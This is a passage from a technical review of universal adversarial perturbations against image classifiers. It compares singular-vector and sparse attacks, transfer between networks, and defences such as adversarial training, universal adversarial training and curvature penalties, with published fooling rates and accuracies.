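| Remove the pooling layers | No change | No change | No change | A different normal subspace |

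The faint pattern is the best way to separate usefulness from smoothness, because it adds a strong clue to the class while barely changing the images' frequencies. The ResNet-18 learned the pattern only when it lay along directions that were easy for the architecture, which suggests that usefulness and architecture together affect what a network learns. Computing N for the same networks would show whether their normals also turned towards the pattern.

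## How well do the shared directions fool inputs and networks they were not computed from?

If the shared weak directions are properties of the network and not just of the photographs used to find them, a vector built from a few dozen photographs should fool the network on thousands of others. If the directions also depend on the training data, as the retraining experiments suggest, the same vector should fool other networks trained on that data. Several teams have tested these predictions by counting how many labels the vector changes. These counts depend heavily on the vector's length, so comparing published rates without accounting for length can be misleading.

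### The first singular vector of 64 photographs

Kamath and colleagues turned the singular-value analysis into an attack. They took the first singular vector of the attack directions for 64 ImageNet photographs, rescaled it, and added it to every photograph in the validation set. The 64 photographs are 0.13% of that set, so nearly all the test photographs played no part in computing the vector.

Kamath and colleagues compared their method with the iterative algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2016. That algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through the photographs one by one. If adding v to a photograph x doesn't change its label, DeepFool finds a small further change that does, and the algorithm adds this change to v. It shrinks v whenever v exceeds the length cap, and stops once v fools a chosen share of the photographs. Kamath and colleagues ran the algorithm on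 the same 64 photographs and scaled the result to the same lengths as their own vectors.

| Network | Source of the vector | Length 18 | Length 32 | Length 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Loss gradients | 12% | 19% | 34% |
| VGG-16 | FGSM | 10% | 17% | 31% |
| VGG-16 | DeepFool | 12% | 20% | 37% |
| VGG-16 | Iterative algorithm | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| VGG-19 | Loss gradients | 13% | 21% | 38% |
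| VGG-19 | FGSM | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| VGG-19 | DeepFool | 11% | 19% | 33% |
| VGG-19 | Iterative algorithm | 11% | 19% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | Loss gradients | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | FGSM | 9% | 14% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | DeepFool | 10% | 17% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | Iterative algorithm | 9% | 16% | 28% |

With 64 photographs, the singular vectors do about as well as the iterative algorithm. But these lengths are in different units from those in the 2016 experiments, so comparing them requires a conversion.

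Kamath and colleagues give the average image length as 450 and say that pixel values run from 0 to 1. These can't both be true, because an image with 150,528 such values has a length of at most 388. They probably measured lengths after the usual preprocessing for these networks, which subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by about 0.225. One unit of length is then about 57 units on the 0–255 pixel scale, so the three columns correspond to lengths of about 1,000, 1,800 and 3,700. By this conversion, length 32 is the closest match for the 2016 cap of 2,000, even though 18 and 2,000 are both 4% of the stated average image lengths.

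At length 32, the singular vectors fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 on 17–21% of photographs. At length 2,000, the iterative algorithm reached 90.3% and 84.5% on the same two architectures with 10,000 training photographs. The two methods are comparable only when both use very few photographs, because more photographs greatly improve the iterative algorithm, whereas the singular vector from 1,024 photographs did no better than the one from 64.

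This is expected because the first singular vector does not account for margins, signs or curvature, while the iterative algorithm responds to actual label changes and can use all three.

The shortest vectors, of length 18, may be little better than noise. Their fooling rates are between 9% and 13%, while random vectors of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 10% of photographs. The networks differ, so a proper comparison would need results for random vectors on VGG and ResNet-50, which Kamath and colleagues don't give.

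### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, got much higher fooling rates from 64 photographs by attacking a hidden layer, one of the intermediate stages of the network's computation. If a layer's output for an image x is h(x), adding a small vector v changes it by about J(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's partial derivatives. They look for the v that maximises

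Σ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q

over the 64 photographs, with no entry of v larger than 1 in size. Here ‖·‖_q^q is the sum of the entries' absolute values raised to the power q, so a larger q gives more weight to the outputs that change most. The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector, with p = ∞ for the limit on single entries.

When p = q = 2, this is the ordinary first singular vector of the vertically stacked Jacobians. The connection with the normal matrix is clearest when the "layer" has only one output, the score difference F, because each Jacobian is then a single row, the gradient of F. The method finds the first singular vector of these gradients at their original lengths. The normal matrix differs only in using gradients taken at the boundary and scaled to length 1.

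For a real hidden layer, the stacked matrix is too large to build. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that it would take about 30 terabytes for the first pooling layer of VGG-19. They use a generalised power method that only needs products with the matrix:

1. Multiply the current v by every Jacobian.
2. Raise the size of each resulting number to the power q − 1 and keep its sign.
3. Multiply by the transposed Jacobians and add the results.
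4. Replace every entry of the sum with its sign, and repeat.

The final vector has entries of plus or minus 1. Khrulkov and Oseledets multiply it by 10, so every pixel value changes by 10 on the 0–255 scale.

With q = 10, the best layers gave fooling rates of 52% for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet-50 on the 50,000 validation photographs. With q = 5, the rate for VGG-19 rose to about 63%. Sixteen photographs were enough to reach a fooling rate of 56%.

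Vectors computed from layers near the input fooled the network most often, and their patterns look like edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that these perturbations ruin the network's detection of edges. The singular value, which measures how much a vector changes its layer, does not predict how often the vector fools the network. In VGG-19, a vector with a singular value of 785 fooled the network on 60% of photographs, while a vector from another layer, with a singular value of 1,275, fooled it on only 33%.

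This is good evidence that one fixed pattern can disturb the early layers on most photographs, but weaker evidence about boundary normals. A vector can change many of an early layer's hundreds of thousands of outputs without moving the photograph towards the nearest boundary. Testing whether the vector lies in the normal subspace would require projecting it onto that subspace.

#### Perturbing only a few pixels

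In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) adapted the method to change only 5% of the pixels. After each round of multiplication, they kept the largest entries and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as the search went on. They computed each vector from 256 photographs, chose the layer and other settings on 5,000 more, and tested on the rest of the ImageNet validation set. For comparison, they ran the original dense method, which changes every pixel.

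| Network | Sparse vector | Dense vector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 94.8% | 35.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 94.6% | 50.1% |
| WideResNet-101 | 94.4% | 36.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 89.1% | 34.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.0% | 27.9% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 52.5% | 26.0% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.2% | 13.5% |

The sparse vectors look far stronger, but they are also far longer. Each altered pixel can change by the full range from black to white, while the dense vector changes each pixel by 10/255 of that range. For a 224 by 224 photograph, this makes the sparse vector between 3.3 and 5.7 times as long as the dense one, depending on whether each speck alters one colour channel or all three. (Clipping pixels to the valid range would reduce the difference.)

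Kuvshinova and colleagues also looked for the number of pixels at which the sparse vector only matches the dense one's performance. For four convolutional networks, it was between 0.27% and 0.56% of the image. By the same arithmetic, the sparse vector is then 0.8 to 1.9 times as long as the dense one, so most of the sparse method's advantage seems to come from length. Random black and white specks on 5% of the pixels would be a useful control, but the main comparison includes only other attacks.

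The vector for ViT has an unusual pattern, with the altered pixels forming a nearly regular grid along the joins between the square patches into which ViT divides each photograph. When the team altered 4 by 4 squares instead of single pixels and left the other settings unchanged, ViT's fooling rate fell from 52.5% to 15.4%, whereas ResNet-101's stayed around 90% or above. So a transformer can have a shared weakness that comes directly from how it divides the image. Kuvshinova and colleagues measured fooling rates, not normals, so their results don't show how many such directions transformers have.

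### The methods at similar length

Most of these experiments include VGG-19. Changing each of an image's 150,528 pixel values by 10 gives a vector of Euclidean length 10√150,528, or about 3,880. The longest vectors of Kamath and colleagues are about as long but spread the change less evenly, so some pixel values change by more than 10.

| Method | Photographs used | Fooling rate on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
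| Iterative algorithm, 2016 | 10,000 | 77.8% |
| Singular vector of a hidden layer, q = 5 | 64 | about 63% |
| First singular vector of loss gradients | 64 | 38% |
| Iterative algorithm, scaled to length 64 | 64 | 31% |
| Iterative algorithm, pixel change of at most 10 | 64 | 14% |

The results in the last two rows differ even though both use the same algorithm and the same number of photographs. A likely reason is that the algorithm stops once it has fooled enough of the photographs it was given. With only 64, it can stop well before the vector reaches the cap. Kamath and colleagues scaled their vector up to the cap, but Khrulkov and Oseledets, whose experiment produced the 14%, don't mention doing so.

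The hidden-layer method works best of these when the sample is small. It outperforms the first singular vector of the gradients, which suggests that the single most common attack direction, though easy to compute, is a poor universal perturbation for these networks.

### Transfer to other networks

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks and tested each one on all six, with a maximum pixel change of 10. The table lists each perturbation's fooling rate on the network it was computed from, then the lowest, highest and average rates on the other five.

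| Computed on | Same network | Lowest on another network | Highest on another network | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% (CaffeNet) | 73.1% (VGG-19) | 62% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) | 73.5% (VGG-16) | 61% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 71.8% (CaffeNet) | 50% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 74.0% (VGG-F) | 50% |
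| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% (VGG-19) | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) | 47% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% (VGG-16) | 46.2% (VGG-F) | 43% |

On average, a perturbation fools the network it was computed from on 84% of photographs and other networks on 52%. Transfer is strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The perturbation for VGG-19 fools every network on at least 53.6% of photographs, while the weakest pairs of perturbation and network have fooling rates just below 40%.

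The fooling rate between two networks depends on which one the perturbation was computed from. VGG-16's perturbation fools VGG-F on 63.4% of photographs, while VGG-F's fools VGG-16 on only 42.1%. Subspace overlap can't explain this difference by itself, because it is the same whichever network comes first. Margins probably matter too, since VGG-F is also easier to fool with its own perturbation.

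A singular vector computed from one network can fool another network more often than that network's own vector does. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that VGG-19's vector fooled VGG-16 on 60% of photographs, compared with 52% for VGG-16's own, and fooled ResNet-50 on 47%, compared with 44% for ResNet-50's own. They attribute this to all these networks learning to detect edges.

The sparse vectors show the same effect more strongly. ViT's vector fooled ResNet-101 on 98.3% of photographs, more than ResNet-101's own vector did. The vectors from the eight other networks fooled ResNet-101 on 76–98% of photographs, but EfficientNet-B3 on only 9–15%. The fooling rate therefore depends much more on the network under attack than on the one that supplied the vector. Some networks may simply be sensitive to scattered bright and dark specks, whichever network determined their positions.

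### How many directions transfer?

Each entry in a transfer table tests one vector. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count how many independent directions transfer. They looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations around a single input, each with a large enough component along the loss gradient.

A short lemma gives the largest possible number. Let g be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let u_1, …, u_k be perpendicular unit vectors whose components along g are all at least α. The squared components add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras, so kα² ≤ 1 and k is at most 1/α². To reach this limit, one chooses the vectors so that g is their sum divided by √k, which gives each of them a component of 1/√k. For α = 0.2, there are 25 such vectors, each about 78 degrees from the gradient. (The formula for α in the paper is printed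 upside down, but the lemma is correct.)

The team first tested two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with perturbations of length 5, which is more than half the length of a typical digit image. On average, 44.28 perpendicular directions fooled the first network, and 24.87 of those also fooled the second. Random perturbations from the space these directions span fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. With two convolutional networks, an average of only 15.18 directions fooled the first, and 2.24 of those also fooled the second.

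The figure of about 25 counts the perpendicular directions that work as attacks around one input at a given perturbation length, whereas the singular values of N measure how normals vary across inputs. The figure is therefore not the dimension of a subspace of shared normals. Suppose two copies of a two-class linear classifier have a margin of 1 at some input. A perturbation of length 5 crosses the boundary if its direction has a component of at least 0.2 along the normal, so the lemma gives 25 perpendicular directions, and all of them transfer. Yet the normals of both classifiers lie on a single line. If the allowed length were 2.5, the count would fall to 6 with no change to either classifier.

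#### How close the two boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues also compared where different models' boundaries lie on MNIST. They moved each digit along an adversarial direction for one network and recorded where it crossed each model's boundary. For a pair of neural networks, the first boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the two crossings were 0.32 apart. A perturbation of length 5 easily covers both distances, so transfer is not surprising.

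A small gap roughly limits the angle θ between the two networks' normals. Suppose both boundaries are flat and both margins are 1.64. A digit moved along the first network's normal then crosses the second boundary after a distance of 1.64/cos θ. If that distance is 1.64 + 0.32 = 1.96, θ is about 33 degrees. This is indirect evidence that the two networks' normals are fairly well aligned at the same digit, although it relies on averages and assumes equal margins.

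#### Directions that come from the data

The same team found a transferable direction without using any network. For the MNIST digits 3 and 7, they computed the difference between the average images of the two digits, then shifted each image a distance of 4 along that direction, towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The sign of the shift depends on the digit's class, so this is a universal direction rather than a universal perturbation. They got a similar result on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malware or benign, where changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features per app reduced a neural network's accuracy to 72%.

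However, two models can both be vulnerable to small perturbations without being fooled by the same ones. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels so that they had the same sign in every image of a 7 and opposite signs in every image of a 3, a clue that a quadratic classifier can use but a linear one can't. Small perturbations could still fool each model, but those made for one no longer fooled the other. Before the change, they had transferred more than 60% of the time.

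### Measuring whether two networks share a subspace

A single vector could transfer between two networks whose normal subspaces are almost entirely different. Suppose each network has a 100-dimensional normal subspace, and the two subspaces share one axis but are otherwise perpendicular. A vector along the shared axis could fool both networks. But if each network's normals are spread evenly over its subspace, the first network's subspace captures only 1% of the energy of the second network's normals.

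Transfer does not require even one shared axis. A long vector can cross boundaries that it runs almost parallel to, and if the boundaries curve, a vector can be effective even when it is perpendicular to every normal.

Principal angles compare whole subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the two subspaces are identical, all the angles are zero. In the example with one shared axis, the first angle is zero and the other 99 are 90 degrees.

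In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces for LeNet and NiN, alongside those for two random subspaces. They report that the first few angles are very small, but give no values in the text. For larger networks, they checked visually by plotting cross-sections of VGG-16's boundary along one direction from a subspace computed for CaffeNet. The cross-sections were positively curved for most images.

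Both checks concern S_c, the subspace of shared positive curvature, not the normal subspace. Their results fit the team's view that shared curvature explains why universal perturbations transfer. But here too, random subspaces are an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with equally smooth patterns would show how much of the overlap is specific to the networks.

The most direct measurement for normals is the energy that network A's normal subspace captures from network B's normals at new inputs. This can be compared with the energy that B's own subspace captures from the same normals, and with the energy that an equally smooth subspace captures. If A's subspace captures nearly as much as B's and much more than the smooth one, the networks share a normal subspace. The calculation also tests whether A's subspace is adversarially viable for B, as Dohmatob and colleagues define the term, but with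 normals in place of gradients.

A simpler statistic is the cosine between the two networks' gradients at the same input. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that, for models that distinguish MNIST 8s from 9s, a higher cosine correlates with more similar adversarial perturbations. The paper cautions that the cosine is only a relative guide to transfer, which also depends on the size of the target model's gradients.

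If two networks have nearly the same normal at every input, they must have nearly the same normal subspace, but they can also share a subspace when their normals differ at every input. For example, network A's normals could point along the first axis for cats and the second for dogs, while network B's point along the second for cats and the first for dogs. Both sets span the same plane, but the cosine between the two networks' normals is zero at every image. A low average cosine therefore doesn't rule out a shared subspace.

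*PubDef* (2023) applies principal component analysis to 264 adversarial examples of one test image, made with several source models, to see whether they lie near a low-dimensional subspace. This tests whether different models' attacks share a subspace around that image. Testing whether normals share a subspace across images as well as networks requires normals from both networks at many images.

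## Can training remove the shared directions?

If many inputs share a few weak directions, an obvious defence is to train the network on images perturbed along those directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in their 2016 paper, with little success. Later training methods have made networks much harder to fool with a fixed vector. It is less clear whether they do this by spreading out the boundary normals, moving the boundary further away, or flattening it.

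### Training on a fixed pool of perturbations

The team computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, an early ImageNet network, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 10. Before retraining, such a perturbation fooled the network on 93.7% of validation photographs. They then trained the network for five more passes through the training set. Half of the time, they added one of the ten perturbations, chosen at random, to the training photograph. They scaled the perturbation to the smallest size that changed the network's label for that photograph.

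A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of photographs. After a second round of retraining with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) attribute this failure to S_c, the subspace of shared positive curvature. S_c contains many universal perturbations that are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a network can become robust to some of them and remain vulnerable to the rest.

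Suppose S_c has 100 dimensions and retraining makes the network immune to everything in the span of the ten perturbations. A typical vector in S_c has about 10% of its squared length in that span. Removing this part leaves a vector about 95% as long, so the attacker loses little.

This explains the first round better than the later ones. If S_c stayed the same and each round blocked ten more dimensions, ten rounds would block all 100. The team saw no such progress, though they don't say how many rounds they tried. Each new pool came from the latest network, so the network may have become vulnerable again to perturbations from earlier rounds. Retraining may also have created new weak directions. Projecting the new universal perturbations onto the original S_c would help distinguish these explanations, but the team doesn't report doing so.

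Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network overfits to the pool of perturbations because the pool doesn't change during training. To prevent this, they compute new perturbations as the network learns.

### Adversarial training on each image

Standard adversarial training chooses the weights w to minimise

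(1/N) Σ_i max_{‖r_i‖≤ε} loss(w, x_i + r_i),

so each of the N training images gets its own worst perturbation of size at most ε. The usual way to search for that perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several steps that increase the loss and returns to the allowed range after each step.

This also protects against universal perturbations of the same size. Mummadi and colleagues prove that the average loss from the worst universal perturbation is never greater than the average loss when each image gets its own worst perturbation, because an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image can always choose the same one for all of them. The gap between these losses can be large, as in the balanced two-class linear classifier, where a universal perturbation fools at most half of the inputs.

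In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of training on CIFAR-10, using a wide residual network and a maximum pixel change of 8. They computed a new universal perturbation for each trained network. The table gives each network's accuracy.

| Training | No perturbation | Universal perturbation | Separate perturbations (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
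| Standard | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

PGD training almost eliminates the effect of the universal perturbation, but it lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by about eight percentage points. FGSM training, which uses only one step, protects much less.

Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy because the fooling rate also counts images that change from a wrong label to the right one. Their accuracies still limit what the fooling rate can be. The standard network's accuracy drops by 86 percentage points, so its fooling rate is at least 86%. The PGD-trained network classifies at least 73% of images correctly both with and without the perturbation, so its fooling rate is at most 27%.

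The protection applies only to universal perturbations no larger than those used in training. On ImageNet, universal attacks typically change pixels by up to 10, while perturbations computed separately for each image often do considerable damage at size 2. Shafahi and colleagues knew of no ImageNet network that could withstand per-image perturbations of size 10.

After adversarial training, Gupta and colleagues saw the singular values fall more slowly, and Paiton and colleagues saw a flatter, more distant boundary. Shafahi and colleagues measured accuracy but not singular values, so their results don't show whether PGD training spread out the normals.

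#### One perturbation for several images

Mummadi and colleagues split each training batch into groups of s images and compute one shared PGD perturbation for each group. With s = 1, each image gets its own perturbation, as in ordinary adversarial training. As s grows, the training loss becomes a tighter upper bound on the loss from the worst universal perturbation, and the computation time stays about the same.

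They also cap the loss from each image during the search. The usual training loss has no upper limit, so without a cap the search could reach a high total loss by making the network extremely confident in the wrong label for a few images while leaving the rest correctly classified.

Mummadi and colleagues measure robustness by the size of the smallest universal perturbation that causes a chosen error rate. Their method tripled this size on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and increased it fivefold on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by no more than 5%.

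### Updating one perturbation during training

Universal adversarial training, the method that Shafahi and colleagues propose, moves the maximum outside the average:

min_w max_{‖δ‖≤ε} (1/N) Σ_i loss(w, x_i + δ).

The same δ now applies to every image. For each batch, the algorithm first updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. It then computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to δ, moves each entry of δ by ε in the direction of that gradient's sign, and clips the result to the allowed range. It keeps δ for the next batch instead of resetting it, so training takes only about twice as long as usual.

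The algorithm stores only one perturbation, but the network trains on many different ones. Each update can move an entry of δ by ε, so the entry can go from one end of its range to the other in two batches, and the CIFAR-10 training ran for 80,000 batches. The pool for VGG-F, by contrast, stayed the same for five passes through the data.

On CIFAR-10, universal adversarial training gave higher accuracy than PGD training, both on clean images and on images with a universal perturbation. It also worked on ImageNet, where the perturbation could change each pixel by at most 10. The perturbation reduced accuracy from 56.4% to 3.9% for a normally trained AlexNet, but only from 49.5% to 42.0% for a universally trained one. For the much deeper ResNet-101, universal training raised accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 74.4%.

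Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether a single, gradually updated perturbation could stay effective as the weights changed. The new attacks on the trained networks suggest that it stays effective enough. A version that needs less computation, which updates the weights and δ at the same time, gave less protection. Its accuracy under a universal attack was 86.1% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% for AlexNet.

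Perturbations computed separately for each image still reduced the universally trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 17.2%. Most images therefore remain close to the boundary, at least when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, even though the attack found no single perturbation that moves many of them across it. The normals may have spread out, or the boundary may have lost its shared positive curvature. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that universal perturbations for the trained networks had much less visible structure, but they didn't compute the singular values of the normals.

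### Penalising curvature

The 2017 analysis proposed that training should suppress the subspace of shared positive curvature. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) tested a broader penalty, called CURE, on the curvature of the loss.

Near an image x, they approximate the loss by a quadratic function. Let g be its gradient at x, c the increase in loss needed to change the label, and ν the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. They prove that, under this approximation, the margin is at least

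(‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, this lower bound is 1/3 for ν = 12 and 1/2 for ν = 4, and it approaches 1 as ν approaches zero. Reducing the curvature therefore increases the guaranteed margin if the gradient stays the same.

Computing the full Hessian for every image would take too long, so CURE compares two gradients and adds the penalty

γ‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖²

to the training loss. Here z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient, h is a step length, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the gradient is the same at both points. Each evaluation takes two gradient computations, compared with about ten for a strong adversarial attack.

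The team fine-tuned trained networks for 20 passes through the data. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a maximum pixel change of 8.

| Network and training | No perturbation | Separate perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 94.6% | 0.0% |
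| WideResNet-28-10, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training. Some defences only appear to work because they make gradients uninformative, so the team also tried stronger attacks on the WideResNet. Its accuracy was 41.1% under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under a gradient-free attack.

The CURE team didn't test universal perturbations or compute the singular values of the normals. But the inequality from Mummadi and colleagues gives a lower bound on robustness to universal perturbations. If PGD comes close to finding the worst perturbation for each image, the WideResNet must keep an accuracy of at least about 41% under any universal perturbation of the same size. The standard wide network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked kept only 9.2%, so CURE probably reduces vulnerability to universal perturbations.

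The penalty could still miss the curvature that matters most for universal perturbations. It measures how the gradient changes along z, which points roughly towards the boundary, but the shared positive curvature is in directions along the boundary. In the earlier example G(z) = z_1 + z_2²/4 − 1, with inputs at z_2 = 0, the gradient doesn't change along the first axis, so a penalty of this kind would be zero. Yet any vector longer than 2 along the second axis is a universal perturbation.

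This seems to be less of a problem for the trained networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that CURE also reduced the overall size of the Hessian, which they estimated from random directions. The Hessian's full set of eigenvalues resembled that of an adversarially fine-tuned network. Recomputing S_c after training, then testing vectors from it, would show whether any shared positive curvature remained.

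They also observed that simple attacks work nearly as well as complex ones when the loss is close to linear. By that rule, the accuracies in Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison suggest that universal training leaves more curvature than PGD training. The universally trained network had 37.3% accuracy under FGSM and 17.2% under PGD, a gap of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the PGD-trained network.

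*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalises an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network to enlarge the certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. The guarantee also covers universal perturbations, but only those shorter than the radius.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training remains the standard defence. Paiton and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it is widely considered the state of the art. Because it reduces accuracy, researchers have looked for defences that reduce it less, particularly against universal attacks.

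Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that universal perturbations reduce the entropy of a network's deeper layers, meaning that a few units dominate those layers' outputs. Their method perturbs ordinary images to lower this entropy, then fine-tunes the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training data and no universal perturbations.

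The tests used targeted attacks, which are meant to make the network give every image one chosen label. The success rate is the share of images from other classes that receive that label. The table gives averages over seven networks for Democratic Training and six for the other methods.

| Fine-tuning method | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Change in accuracy without attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
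| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 |
| Pool of ten universal perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 |
| PGD, with the target label known | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 |
| PGD, untargeted | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 |

TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness, resists the attacks best but reduces accuracy on unperturbed images much more than Democratic Training does. Sun and colleagues used the same small set of images for the PGD methods as for Democratic Training, so full adversarial training can probably achieve more than those rows show.

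A larger concern is that Sun and colleagues describe computing perturbations for the original networks but don't mention computing new ones after fine-tuning. This matters because the 76.2% fooling rate in the VGG-F experiment came from a newly computed perturbation. If Sun and colleagues tested with the old perturbations, their results show that the fine-tuned networks resist known perturbations, but not that the shared weak directions are gone. They measured entropy, so the effect on the normals is also unknown.

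### What would a flatter spectrum mean?

If training makes the singular values of N fall more slowly, the normals point in more varied directions. The singular values don't measure how far the inputs are from the boundary, because N contains only unit vectors. For example, training could double every margin without changing the singular values.

A model with two parameters shows the difference. Every input has a margin of M, the boundaries are flat, and the normals are spread evenly over all directions in an m-dimensional subspace. Each of the m leading directions then captures 1/m of the energy, whatever the value of M. As in the earlier flat-boundary calculations, separate vectors for each input need a length of M, and a universal direction that works on 80% of inputs needs a length of about

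3.9 M√m.

| Network | Margin, M | Dimension, m | Energy in each leading direction | Length for separate vectors | Length for a universal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 39 |
| Normals spread out | 1 | 400 | 0.25% | 1 | 79 |
| Margins double | 2 | 100 | 1% | 2 | 78 |
| Normals spread out, margins shrink | 0.25 | 400 | 0.25% | 0.25 | 20 |

Spreading the normals over four times as many dimensions protects against a universal direction about as well as doubling the margins, but it does not protect against separate vectors. In the last row, the spectrum is flatter than before training, but the network is easier to fool in both ways.

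The universally trained CIFAR-10 network resembles the second row, since it resists universal perturbations much better than those made separately for each image. PGD training increases the margins, as in the third row, and may also spread out the normals. But flat boundaries are an assumption of the model. If the boundaries have positive curvature K in a shared direction perpendicular to the normals, a universal perturbation needs a length of only √(2M/K), which doesn't depend on m. Training could therefore remove a universal weakness by reducing K, without changing the margins or the spectrum.

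Testing how a defence affects the shared directions requires at least three measurements before and after training: the margins, the energy that the leading directions capture on new inputs, and the length of a newly computed universal perturbation at a fixed fooling rate. If the perturbation has to be longer after training but the other two measurements haven't changed, reduced curvature is a likely explanation.
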